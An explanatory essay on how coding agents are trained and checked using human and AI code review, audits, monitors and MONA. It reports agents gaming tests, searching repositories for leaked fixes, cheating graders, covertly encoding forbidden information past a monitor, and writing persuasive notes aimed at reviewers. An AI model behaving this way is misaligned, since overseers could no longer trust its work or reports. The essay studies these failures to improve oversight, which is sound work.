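OpenAI wants the automated checks it uses in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. A reviewer deployed on real pull requests has to be more selective, because an oversensitive one would soon annoy its users, and they would stop reading its comments. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted.

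An oversensitive check is less of a problem in training because the agent learns from the difference in reward between good and bad patches. Suppose a strict check passes 60% of sound patches and 5% of faulty ones, while a lenient check passes 95% and 50%. The strict check wrongly fails far more sound patches. But if each pass earns a reward of 1, a sound patch earns 0.55 more than a faulty one on average under the strict check, and only 0.45 more under the lenient one. The strict check therefore gives the better training signal, provided its false alarms are fairly random. If it always failed short functions, for example, the agent would learn to write long ones.

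Trębacz and colleagues warn that using a single verifier for both jobs "risks failure in both". An agent trained too hard to satisfy the verifier may write overly cautious or stylised code, which frustrates users and makes the later review worse. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer as a separate task, but also monitors how well the reviewer grades Codex's own work.

Another reason to keep the two apart is that an agent rewarded for passing a check will tend to produce more of the faulty patches that the check misses, just as it would with faults that human reviewers miss. Running the same check again before the merge would then reveal little, but a different reviewer might still catch some of the remaining faults.

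### Has OpenAI's reviewer kept up with its agent?

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely on its own. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of users' reactions to its comments were positive.

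These figures are good evidence that the reviewer finds problems developers consider worth fixing. Trębacz and colleagues go further and suggest that oversight isn't being meaningfully weakened, because the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on code written by Codex and code written by people. They admit they have no clean, direct measure of this and that the two groups of pull requests may differ in other ways.

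The seven-point gap is hard to interpret, because the reviewer might raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or developers might care less about code they didn't write. A bigger problem is that the percentages count only the comments the reviewer made. Suppose Codex's pull requests contain 100 serious bugs, and the reviewer comments on 50 of them. If a later version of Codex adds another 50 that the reviewer can't detect, the number of missed bugs will double from 50 to 100, but the reviewer's comments and the share developers act on will stay the same.

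This could happen because the agent and the reviewer are the same model performing different tasks. OpenAI expects both to improve together. That would help with bugs that a more capable model can spot, but if the model misunderstands, for example, how a library handles time zones, it may write the mistake and then approve it. The company also watches for signs that the agent is learning to game or avoid its own checks, although an agent could produce faults that the reviewer misses without learning to do either.

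OpenAI ran a more controlled test with known bugs, varying how much computation the reviewer could use and measuring the share of bugs it found. The reviewer found many of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computation that the agent had spent writing the code. However, it consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, and its performance fell faster on model-written code as it was given less computation. This is a problem for a company that plans to check huge numbers of agent patches using little computation on each.

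The test probably also made the reviewer look better than it was. The known bugs came from an earlier OpenAI review model's comments, which people had confirmed, so the test left out any bug that both the earlier model and the people had missed. The results show that the new reviewer can find most of what its predecessor found, but they don't measure how many bugs both miss.

OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes. This is more relevant because it concerns what happened to the code after it was merged, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't separate Codex's pull requests from people's. The evidence supports using the reviewer as an extra check, but it doesn't show whether the share of agent bugs that escape review is rising or falling. An expert audit of Codex pull requests that received no comments would be a better way to find out.

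### Faults that author and reviewer both miss

A model from another company might not share the agent's blind spots. In April 2026, GitHub released Rubber Duck, an experimental feature that has GPT-5.4 review a Claude model's work. It checks the plan, then any complex code, and then the tests before the agent runs them. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) explains that a model reviewing its own output is still limited by the training data and blind spots that produced it.

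In one of GitHub's examples, an agent changed where NodeBB, a program for running web forums, stored information about email confirmations. Rubber Duck noticed that three other files still read from the old location, which would have broken the confirmation page without producing an error. The nightly job in the invoice example was a similar problem, and a person looking only at the edited lines would probably have missed it.

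On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, adding Rubber Duck to Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the more capable Claude Opus. On long tasks involving at least three files, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer than without it. These results don't show how much of the benefit came from using a different company's model, since a second look by Sonnet itself might have achieved some of it.

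GitHub has since compared one model with two on ReviewBench, its own benchmark for AI reviewers. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. If two reviewers each missed 40% of bugs for unrelated reasons, both would miss the same bug only 16% of the time. In GitHub's test, the pair still missed about a third of critical bugs. This suggests that adding a second model is far from a complete solution, although the comparison doesn't directly measure how often both models miss the same bugs, because they had to split the budget.

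GitHub's three review tiers show similarly modest gains from adding reviewers:

| Tier | How it works | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four reviewers vote on each finding | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three reviewers, and another that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight reviewers across three models, and another that checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 |

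Max cost about 40 times as much as Lite and caught ten percentage points more. GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so the code may have been easier or harder.

Voting works well against random false alarms, but it can also remove correct findings about bugs that most models overlook. Suppose four reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a subtle bug. The chance that at least one spots it is 76%, but if at least two have to agree before the system posts a comment, the chance that it posts one is only 35%.

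The benchmark itself depends partly on AI. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub built its list of known issues by collecting possible problems from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, and then checking them. An AI judge decides whether findings outside that list are valid. The benchmark doesn't penalise reviewers for missing a fault that none of these sources noticed.

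GitHub's measure on live pull requests has a more serious weakness. GitHub estimates how many problems its AI reviewer catches from how much additional human review is still needed, so the reviewer will appear to improve if people stop looking for faults. Tufano and colleagues found that people who start from an automated review tend to focus on the code it flags, and at the company with the doubling target, a shrinking share of human reviews included any written comment.

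Outside evidence is less encouraging than the companies' own. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. In some of them, using AI agents in review was associated with faster decisions but not better reviews.

Agents also increasingly fix their code before anyone else sees it. Since October 2025, GitHub's coding agent has checked its own changes for security and quality problems and tried to fix them before handing over the pull request. This should reduce the number of faults, but it also changes which ones remain. If an agent's patches contain 40 faults that the automated checks can find and 20 that they can't, and the agent fixes all 40, a person will see cleaner code containing only the faults that the checks missed. The patches before and after revision could also be used as rejected and accepted versions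 in preference training, which would teach the next agent to satisfy the same checks on its first attempt.

### Training the reviewer for approval

An AI reviewer needs training too, and much of the available feedback comes from the developers whose code it criticises. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that GitHub evaluates its reviewer partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and by whether developers resolve the issues it flags before merging. GitHub once switched to a more advanced model because the rate of positive feedback rose by 6%, even though reviews took 16% longer. GitHub doesn't say that it uses these reactions as rewards, but using them to choose models and settings also favours reviewers that developers like.

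A reviewer can win that approval by finding real bugs, or by not mentioning problems that developers would rather not deal with. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, and developers' replies to them. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, while the other 7.3% led to a discussion. These figures give an idea of how often developers would rather not deal with a problem the reviewer raises.

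Of the rejected comments, 58% were invalid, most often because they described a problem that didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page could keep loading more results forever, but the server already prevented this. The remaining 42% were technically valid, but the developer either preferred another style or had deliberately chosen a quick solution. One developer said the code was still a prototype and turned down a suggestion to handle errors for that reason. These valid but unwanted comments made up nearly a quarter of the whole sample.

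The developer may have been right about the prototype. But if a company records the rejection as evidence of a bad comment, its AI reviewer may learn not to ask for error handling in code that needs it. GitHub (2026) now lets users give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment, which could help separate bad advice from good advice that came at the wrong time. But the reasons would still come from the person whose code is under review. Some of the developers who called a CodeRabbit warning false may have been mistaken, like the participants in the holiday-system experiment who couldn't find a vulnerability after learning that one was there.

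These rejection rates apply only to CodeRabbit comments that received a reply, which were 9% of the about 333,000 comments Lin and colleagues started with. They leave out cases where a developer fixed a problem without replying. GPT-5.1 classified nearly all the replies, although it agreed well with people on a sample. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that its engineers considered fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings incorrect. Both the tools and the measures differ, since a developer can reject a comment without considering it incorrect.

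Lin and colleagues then trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a company could remove them before anyone saw them. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 76%. That is only slightly better than flagging every comment, which would score about 72% if developers rejected 56.3% of them. At that rejection rate, the trained model would also remove roughly half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed.

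The same experiment exposed a weakness in using a general-purpose model as a judge. Without special training, GPT-5.1 identified at most 15% of the comments that developers had rejected. It may have lacked context, since it saw only the comment and sometimes the code change, but a reward based on its judgments would have treated most of the unwanted comments as fine. Another model, CodeLlama-70B, identified 84% under one set of instructions, but only about half of the comments it flagged had been rejected. The choice of judge could therefore change the training signal substantially.

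A company can judge a review comment by what happens when somebody acts on it, without asking anyone whether the comment was good. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues did this with a system called CoRAL in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025). They started with 176,616 examples from GitHub, each containing a code change, a human reviewer's comment and the developer's revision. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B to write comments like the human ones and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

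They tried two rewards for the model's review comments. The first was higher when the comment was similar in meaning to the human one. For the second, another model edited the code using the comment, and the reward was higher the more closely the result matched the developer's actual revision. Both included a KL penalty, because without it the model might write nonsense that scored well.

Rewarding useful edits worked best, raising the comments' median similarity to the human ones from 7.05 with fine-tuning alone to 8.67, on a scale from 0 to 100. Rewarding similar meaning directly raised it only to 7.68. OpenAI's o3-mini, shown each pair of comments in random order to avoid position bias, preferred CoRAL's to the fine-tuned model's in 70% of comparisons and the reverse in 25%. On 100 pairs, its choice matched a person's 76% of the time, so it was a reasonable judge of large differences but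 unreliable on any single pair.

This reward is harder to earn with flattery, because a vague or friendly comment doesn't tell the second model what to change. But it still depends on human judgement, since the target is the developer's revision. Suppose a reviewer suggested printing invoices in the company's time zone whenever the customer had none on file, and the developer did so. CoRAL would reward a model for repeating that bad advice. If the model instead warned about a security flaw the human reviewer had missed, the second model's edit would differ more from the developer's revision, and the reward would probably fall. Comments that lead to one simple edit also have an advantage over warnings about a design that will cause trouble later.

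### When Copilot's approval counts towards a merge

In May 2026, GitHub recommended using automated review to filter agents' pull requests before human review, not to replace human review, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026). By then, AI agents were taking part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub.

In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators could let Copilot's reviews count as required approvals. This is still off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If somebody pushes new code after Copilot approves a change, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

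GitHub had also announced in August that Copilot could automatically review pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. The September announcement doesn't exclude those pull requests from approval. If a project requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, Copilot could apparently write and approve a change that is then merged without a second person reading it. That would extend the closed-loop review described by Selvanayagam and Ghaleb to the decision to merge.

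This matters for training because a merge would no longer mean that a person had approved the code, even in projects that require approval. Suppose people approve 90% of sound patches and 30% of faulty ones, while an AI reviewer approves 90% and 60%. If each reviews half of the patches and all approved patches are merged, the gap in average reward between sound and faulty patches falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors that the agent makes, in which case the extra faulty patches would tend to contain those errors and training would favour them. A critic trained on merges, such as the one built from OpenHands conversations, would learn the same errors.

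A company could leave Copilot's own approvals out of its training data if it records who approved each change. Removing Copilot's influence on human approvals would be harder. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even in projects where Copilot can't approve pull requests. If a developer sees a positive assessment and clicks "Approve" without reading the code, the record will show only a human approval.

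## Which training designs narrow the gap between approval and quality?

Knowing whether a person or Copilot approved a patch doesn't make the approval more accurate. A company can try to improve the training signal by adding other checks to the reward, penalising approved patches that turn out to be faulty, limiting how far ahead the agent learns to plan, or making the agent's work easier to judge. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these lowers the false approval rate of an agent trained on human verdicts, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

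### Tests can't show how the agent found the answer

Tests are the obvious check to combine with approval, but they have gaps in coverage and can't distinguish an agent that fixed a bug from one that copied someone else's fix. Companies often build training tasks from bugs that an open-source project has already fixed, and a carelessly prepared copy of the repository may still contain the fix.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight models three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Gui had removed all later commits from the repositories and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, first in the project's history for later commits, then in Git's internal storage for deleted ones, and then in the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. One model reasoned that it was probably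 in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in its copy of the repository. Another recalled that the original project had fixed the bug, tried to download the code, and worked out its own fix only after every download attempt had failed.

At least one of the eight models made such an attempt in 18 of the 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, did almost nothing suspicious. It queried the installed packages in one task, but that task was about a build failure, where such queries are ordinary work. Some of the actions counted against the other models, such as listing installed libraries, may also have been innocent. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine their training.

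If an agent searches for the maintainers' own fix and finds it, the agent can submit that fix as its patch. The patch passes the tests, and a reviewer would be right to approve it. But training then reinforces searching for existing fixes, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed. Adding approval to the reward wouldn't solve this, because the problem is how the agent worked, which the patch doesn't show.

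### Which checks to combine

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, proposes three criteria for a training signal in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Scalability means that the signal is cheap enough to produce for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness is whether it stays accurate on unusual or adversarial work, and as the agent gets better at earning the reward. The team argues that most existing checks meet only two of the three:

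| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" in the last entry looks generous. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong programs after the model's training, and almost every reviewer without security instructions missed the leaked password. The "yes" might be right for an expert with plenty of time and a thorough method, but not for a reviewer in a hurry.

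The Qwen Team added a monitor to its reinforcement learning to deal with agents that look up answers. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, the agent retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of its training attempts, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The monitor reads the record of each attempt and penalises known shortcuts, such as searching for the original pull request. After each stage of training, another agent inspects a sample of attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

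These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes (calculated) | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A company that looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer problems honestly. The result is impressive, but the monitor used to penalise the agent in training was also used to measure the improvement. Some of that improvement could come from shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise. A separate check that the agent had never trained against would be more convincing. For the same reason, a company shouldn't rely on one reviewer for both training and deployment.

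The Qwen Team also had an agent look for training tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions. Some tests checked something unrelated to the task, while others required the agent to reproduce a typo by the original developer. These faults make the reward wrong even when the agent works honestly. Removing such tasks improved the trained model on two of three benchmarks and left it about the same on the third. Even the best version of the filter made mistakes. About 76% of the tasks it labelled as well matched actually were, and it identified 87% of all well-matched tasks.

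Checks that run the code seem harder to exploit than checks that only read it. When the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages, a judge that looked at the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model wrote longer and longer code. The team then had software click buttons and fill in forms in a real browser, and a judge scored what happened. Code length stayed stable, and test scores were higher. Le and colleagues' success with an attack-based security score suggests the same.

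An agent that grades code can misjudge it even after running it. The Qwen Team had another agent grade whole projects and told it to run tests, but it sometimes repaired a bug before grading the code or dismissed a failure. With further instructions, it picked the best attempt on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but an even longer list of rules lowered that to 59.6%.

How a company combines the checks also matters. Suppose passing the tests, passing a security scan and winning approval each add one point. A patch with a serious vulnerability that only the scan detects earns two points, the same as a secure patch that a reviewer rejects as untidy. If the agent earns a reward only when all three checks pass, the vulnerable patch earns nothing. But a good patch also earns nothing if any check wrongly rejects it. If each check independently passes 90% of good patches, only 73% will pass all three.

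More checks also give an agent more ways to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, notes that complicated grading systems leave more openings, such as build scripts the agent can edit. An attempt to cheat used between 5% and 45% of the tokens that honest work on the same task needed, so cheating would be the easier way to earn a reward if it worked. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited, but no attempt earned a reward, which suggests that careful engineering can keep these openings closed.

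### Treating silence as no verdict

Combining checks does not settle how to use the users' own reactions. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and used a language model to label each user reply. After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. The model labelled unclear replies as neutral.

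The team then adapted KTO, the method that learns from single outputs labelled good or bad. Training pushed the model towards work that users had praised and away from work they had rejected, and used the neutral stretches only as text to imitate. On SWE-bench Verified, this model solved 59.8% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated everything equally. On the company's own benchmark, the figure rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

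Part of the gain may have come from no longer imitating rejected work as if it were good. But in a related method, giving rejected work no weight at all cut the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because a rejected session still contains many sensible steps. Since the benchmarks score code by running tests, the results are good evidence that rejections carry information about correctness as well as taste.

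This design avoids the mistake of counting every user who moves on to the next request as satisfied. It still rewards hiding defects, because users don't complain about defects they don't notice.

### Auditing approved patches

An audit can catch hidden defects that reviewers miss. In the earlier invented example, reviewers approve 90% of correct patches, 10% of patches with a visible defect and 90% of patches with a hidden one. Suppose experts audit a random 10% of the approved patches and find every defect in them. A patch that fails the audit gets a penalty instead of its reward of 1.

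With a penalty of 5, a patch with a hidden defect earns on average

0.9 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5) = 0.36

The same calculation gives the other figures:

| | Correct | Visible defect | Hidden defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Penalty of 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 12 | 0.90 | −0.03 | −0.27 |

With a penalty of 5, hiding a defect still earns a higher expected reward than showing it. That advantage disappears at a penalty of 9. For any audit rate a, the threshold is (1 − a)/a, so a company that audits half of its approved patches needs a penalty of 1, while one that audits 1% needs 99.

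Even a penalty below the threshold helps. Without audits, an agent with a visible defect gains 0.8 by fixing it and 0.8 by hiding it. With a penalty of 5, the agent gains 0.86 by fixing it and 0.32 by hiding it. The agent may still learn to hide defects on tasks where it can't find the fix, but it has much less reason to hide a defect it can fix.

The calculation depends heavily on what share of hidden defects the audits find. If the experts find only half of them, a 10% audit rate works like a 5% rate, and the necessary penalty rises from 9 to 19. No penalty will discourage a kind of defect that the experts never find. The audits also have to be unpredictable, because an agent that can tell which patches the experts will examine, such as those that touch the login page, may learn to be careful only with those patches.

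Rare audits with huge penalties also make poor training data. At an audit rate of 1%, 99 of every 100 approved patches with hidden defects still earn the full reward, and the other produces a very large correction to the agent. A mistaken audit would punish a good patch just as severely. A company could instead train its reward model on the audit results, so that each defect found affects the scores of similar patches, but the reward model might generalise badly.

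Expert time is the main cost of the audits. In the earlier example of 160,000 training attempts, if reviewers approved half and experts spent two hours on each patch in a 10% sample of those approved, the audits would take one person about eight years. They would also give the company a direct estimate of its false approvals.

### Waiting to see what happens

Waiting is a cheaper kind of audit. If somebody reverts a patch or has to fix it a month later, the company can change the patch's label from success to failure. This can catch faults that no reviewer could have seen during the review, such as the effect of the invoice patch on the nightly job.

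There is only indirect evidence that training on delayed outcomes would help. Wang and colleagues got their best agent by training on code that survived in full, but they measured survival only up to the merge. Waiting longer would test the code more thoroughly, though the data would be older. If Cursor released a new agent every five hours and waited 30 days for each outcome, the label would arrive about 144 versions later, when the agent might no longer make the same mistakes. Delayed labels are probably more useful for training a critic or choosing fine-tuning examples than for rapid reinforcement learning.

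Rewarding an agent when its code survives or needs no later fixes also gives it new things to exploit. Code can survive because it works, or because it's so tangled that nobody dares to change it. A patch that catches an error without reporting it will produce fewer bug reports than one that crashes. The agent could learn to write tangled code or hide errors, and a reviewer might not notice until much later.

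### MONA: approving a step without waiting for the result

Farquhar, Varma and other researchers at Google DeepMind studied a related problem, in which an agent does something early on that makes a later reward easier to earn. Their method, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what each step of an agent's work can earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the step that maximises

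reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second part:

reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see the outcome. The agent can still learn to plan ahead if the overseer can see why the plan is good, but it gains nothing from clever preparation that the overseer doesn't understand.

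In one of the experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model by today's standards, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned a reward based on how many of those tests it passed. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for the training to show much.

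Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the reward that the code earned later, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. It then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward. Models trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward than those trained the ordinary way, but higher on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers trained ten models with each method, so the difference probably wasn't due to chance.

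A coding agent that adds tests to its own pull request is in a similar position. Easy tests may both reassure the reviewer and make the automated checks more likely to pass.

MONA works only on tricks that need more than one step, which limits its use in code review. In the same experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and MONA would not have stopped it. If a whole pull request counts as one step, a patch that wrongly wins the reviewer's approval is also a single-step trick. The company could divide the work into smaller steps, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. But someone would then have to judge far more steps, and an edit with a hidden defect could still win approval.

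Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. An agent trained this way may never learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand, and companies could still find reward hacks and fix them one at a time, as Cursor did with Composer. The researchers thought this limitation might be acceptable where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable. Agents have become much more capable since then, so MONA may now be worth using in more cases.

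The method also needs a good overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports small follow-up experiments in another of the original settings, a simple game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time. When a trained model replaced the perfect overseer, the best version still prevented cheating, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. An imperfect overseer may therefore produce an agent that doesn't cheat but isn't very useful. The runs were short, though, and more training might have helped.

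### Should later results affect the reward?

MONA and audits seem to conflict. Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether a step looks like a good idea, and never on what happened afterwards. Audits and survival labels exist because steps that look like good ideas often turn out not to be.

An experiment with loan applications shows what can go wrong when results affect approval. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA, the model learned to convey nationality without mentioning it, by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one.

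The researchers then had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, and used the result as the first step's approval. The model soon learned to signal nationality again, because the copy responded to the tone of the summary. The model hadn't done this under MONA when the approval came from a monitor that only penalised mentions of nationality.

An audit protects against a patch that fools its reviewer, while MONA protects against earlier work that makes later approvals easier to win, such as weak tests or a small change to the project's automated checks. An agent rewarded for its success over a whole month can gain from that small change every time a later patch passes. Under MONA, it can gain from the change only if the overseer approves of the change itself.

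The conflict is greatest for survival labels, because whether code survives depends on what people and other agents do to it later. An audit can avoid most of the problem if the experts judge each patch separately, with their own tests, and the result affects only that patch. Farquhar and colleagues allow an overseer to spend a whole research project on one decision, provided the approval doesn't use the actual result of the agent's action. MONA therefore permits reading a patch very carefully but not counting the bug reports six months later. Running the code in an audit falls somewhere in between.

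For ordinary code review, audits are probably more useful than MONA, because the most serious documented errors involve reviewers wrongly approving single patches. The case for MONA is stronger when an agent can write the tests used to grade it or change the rules for approving its work.

### Training code to be easy to check

Another approach is to help the reviewer make fewer mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made programs harder to read and their faults harder to find. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write solutions that were easier to read and check, although in school mathematics instead of code.

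Their method trains a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution in its helpful role and a wrong one in its sneaky role. The verifier trains on solutions from both roles to tell correct ones from wrong ones, and then the prover trains against the improved verifier. After several rounds, the verifier should be hard to fool, and the helpful prover should write solutions that even a weak checker can follow.

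The researchers then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became difficult for people to evaluate. So a style that is easier for a small model to check seems to be easier for people to check too, which would help companies that can't afford much human feedback. A drawback is that the method also produces a model trained to write convincing mistakes, though its output could be useful for training and testing reviewers.

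Training a model to write solutions that are easier to check lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give that model's accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They suggest using two models, a solver and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. Their own version of the earlier method got 22.3% right.

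Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Their design also requires the translator to present the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so users then rely on the verifier to detect the error.

Both methods would be harder to apply to code. A school maths problem has one right answer, so the researchers always knew which solutions were wrong. A company would have to rely on tests, and a verifier trained on test results would learn to accept whatever passes them. The translator's output would also be harder to check. It's easy to compare the final answers of two maths solutions, but very hard to prove that a tidier patch behaves like the original for every possible input. A rewritten invoice patch might be easier to read but handle a missing time zone differently.

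### Showing reviewers how the agent worked

A company can also give the reviewer more information without changing the code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* tests this by giving AI reviewers access to the record of the agent's messages, commands and results as well as the finished patch.

One example involved cattrs, a Python library for converting data that lets developers register their own conversion functions. The agent wrote in its record that its new feature would still use those functions, which gave the reviewer a specific claim to check. The reviewer registered a function that always returned 999, ran the new feature, and got 1. The patch had ignored the registered function, but the result looked like a normal conversion.

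The researchers ran three coding models on 113 tasks and compared the reviewers' comments with 882 known problems, which a language model had compiled by checking each patch against a reference solution. In an earlier check on human-written pull requests, a similar procedure recovered 81% of the concerns human reviewers raised.

| What the reviewer saw besides the code | Known problems found |
|---|---|
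| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record | 25.9% |
| Only the written messages | 29.0% |
| The full record, which it first turned into a list of questions to check | 30.4% |

The full record helped only a little, perhaps because the reviewers opened about a tenth of it. Turning it into questions worked better, especially for problems that caused a patch to fail its task. Reviewers given the questions found 40.4% of those problems, compared with 22.9% without the record, though there were only 51 of them. The gain doesn't seem to come from posting more comments, since the reviewers posted similar numbers either way.

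Reviewers who saw the record may have found more mistakes partly because it included the user's request. The reviewers who saw only the code didn't get a description of the task, and knowing what the user wanted should help a reviewer find mistakes, with or without the rest of the record. To separate the two effects, the study would need another group that saw the code and the request. Reviewers who saw only the code also found some problems that the others missed, so a company might want both kinds of review, although doing both would take more tokens and time.

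The study didn't test human reviewers, who have even less patience for long records. A short list of questions might suit them better, since a simple instruction to look for security problems helped many more people find the leaked password.

Showing the record to the reviewer is riskier when the reviewer's approval is the reward. The agent writes its own messages, so training could favour messages that make the patch sound safe, much as Claude Mythos Preview learned to write notes to "the reviewer". Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that letting an agent explain itself before the overseer decides can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Command output is harder to fake, although the agent still chooses which commands to run. A cautious company could let the reviewer treat the agent's messages as claims to test, and base approval on the results of the reviewer's own tests.
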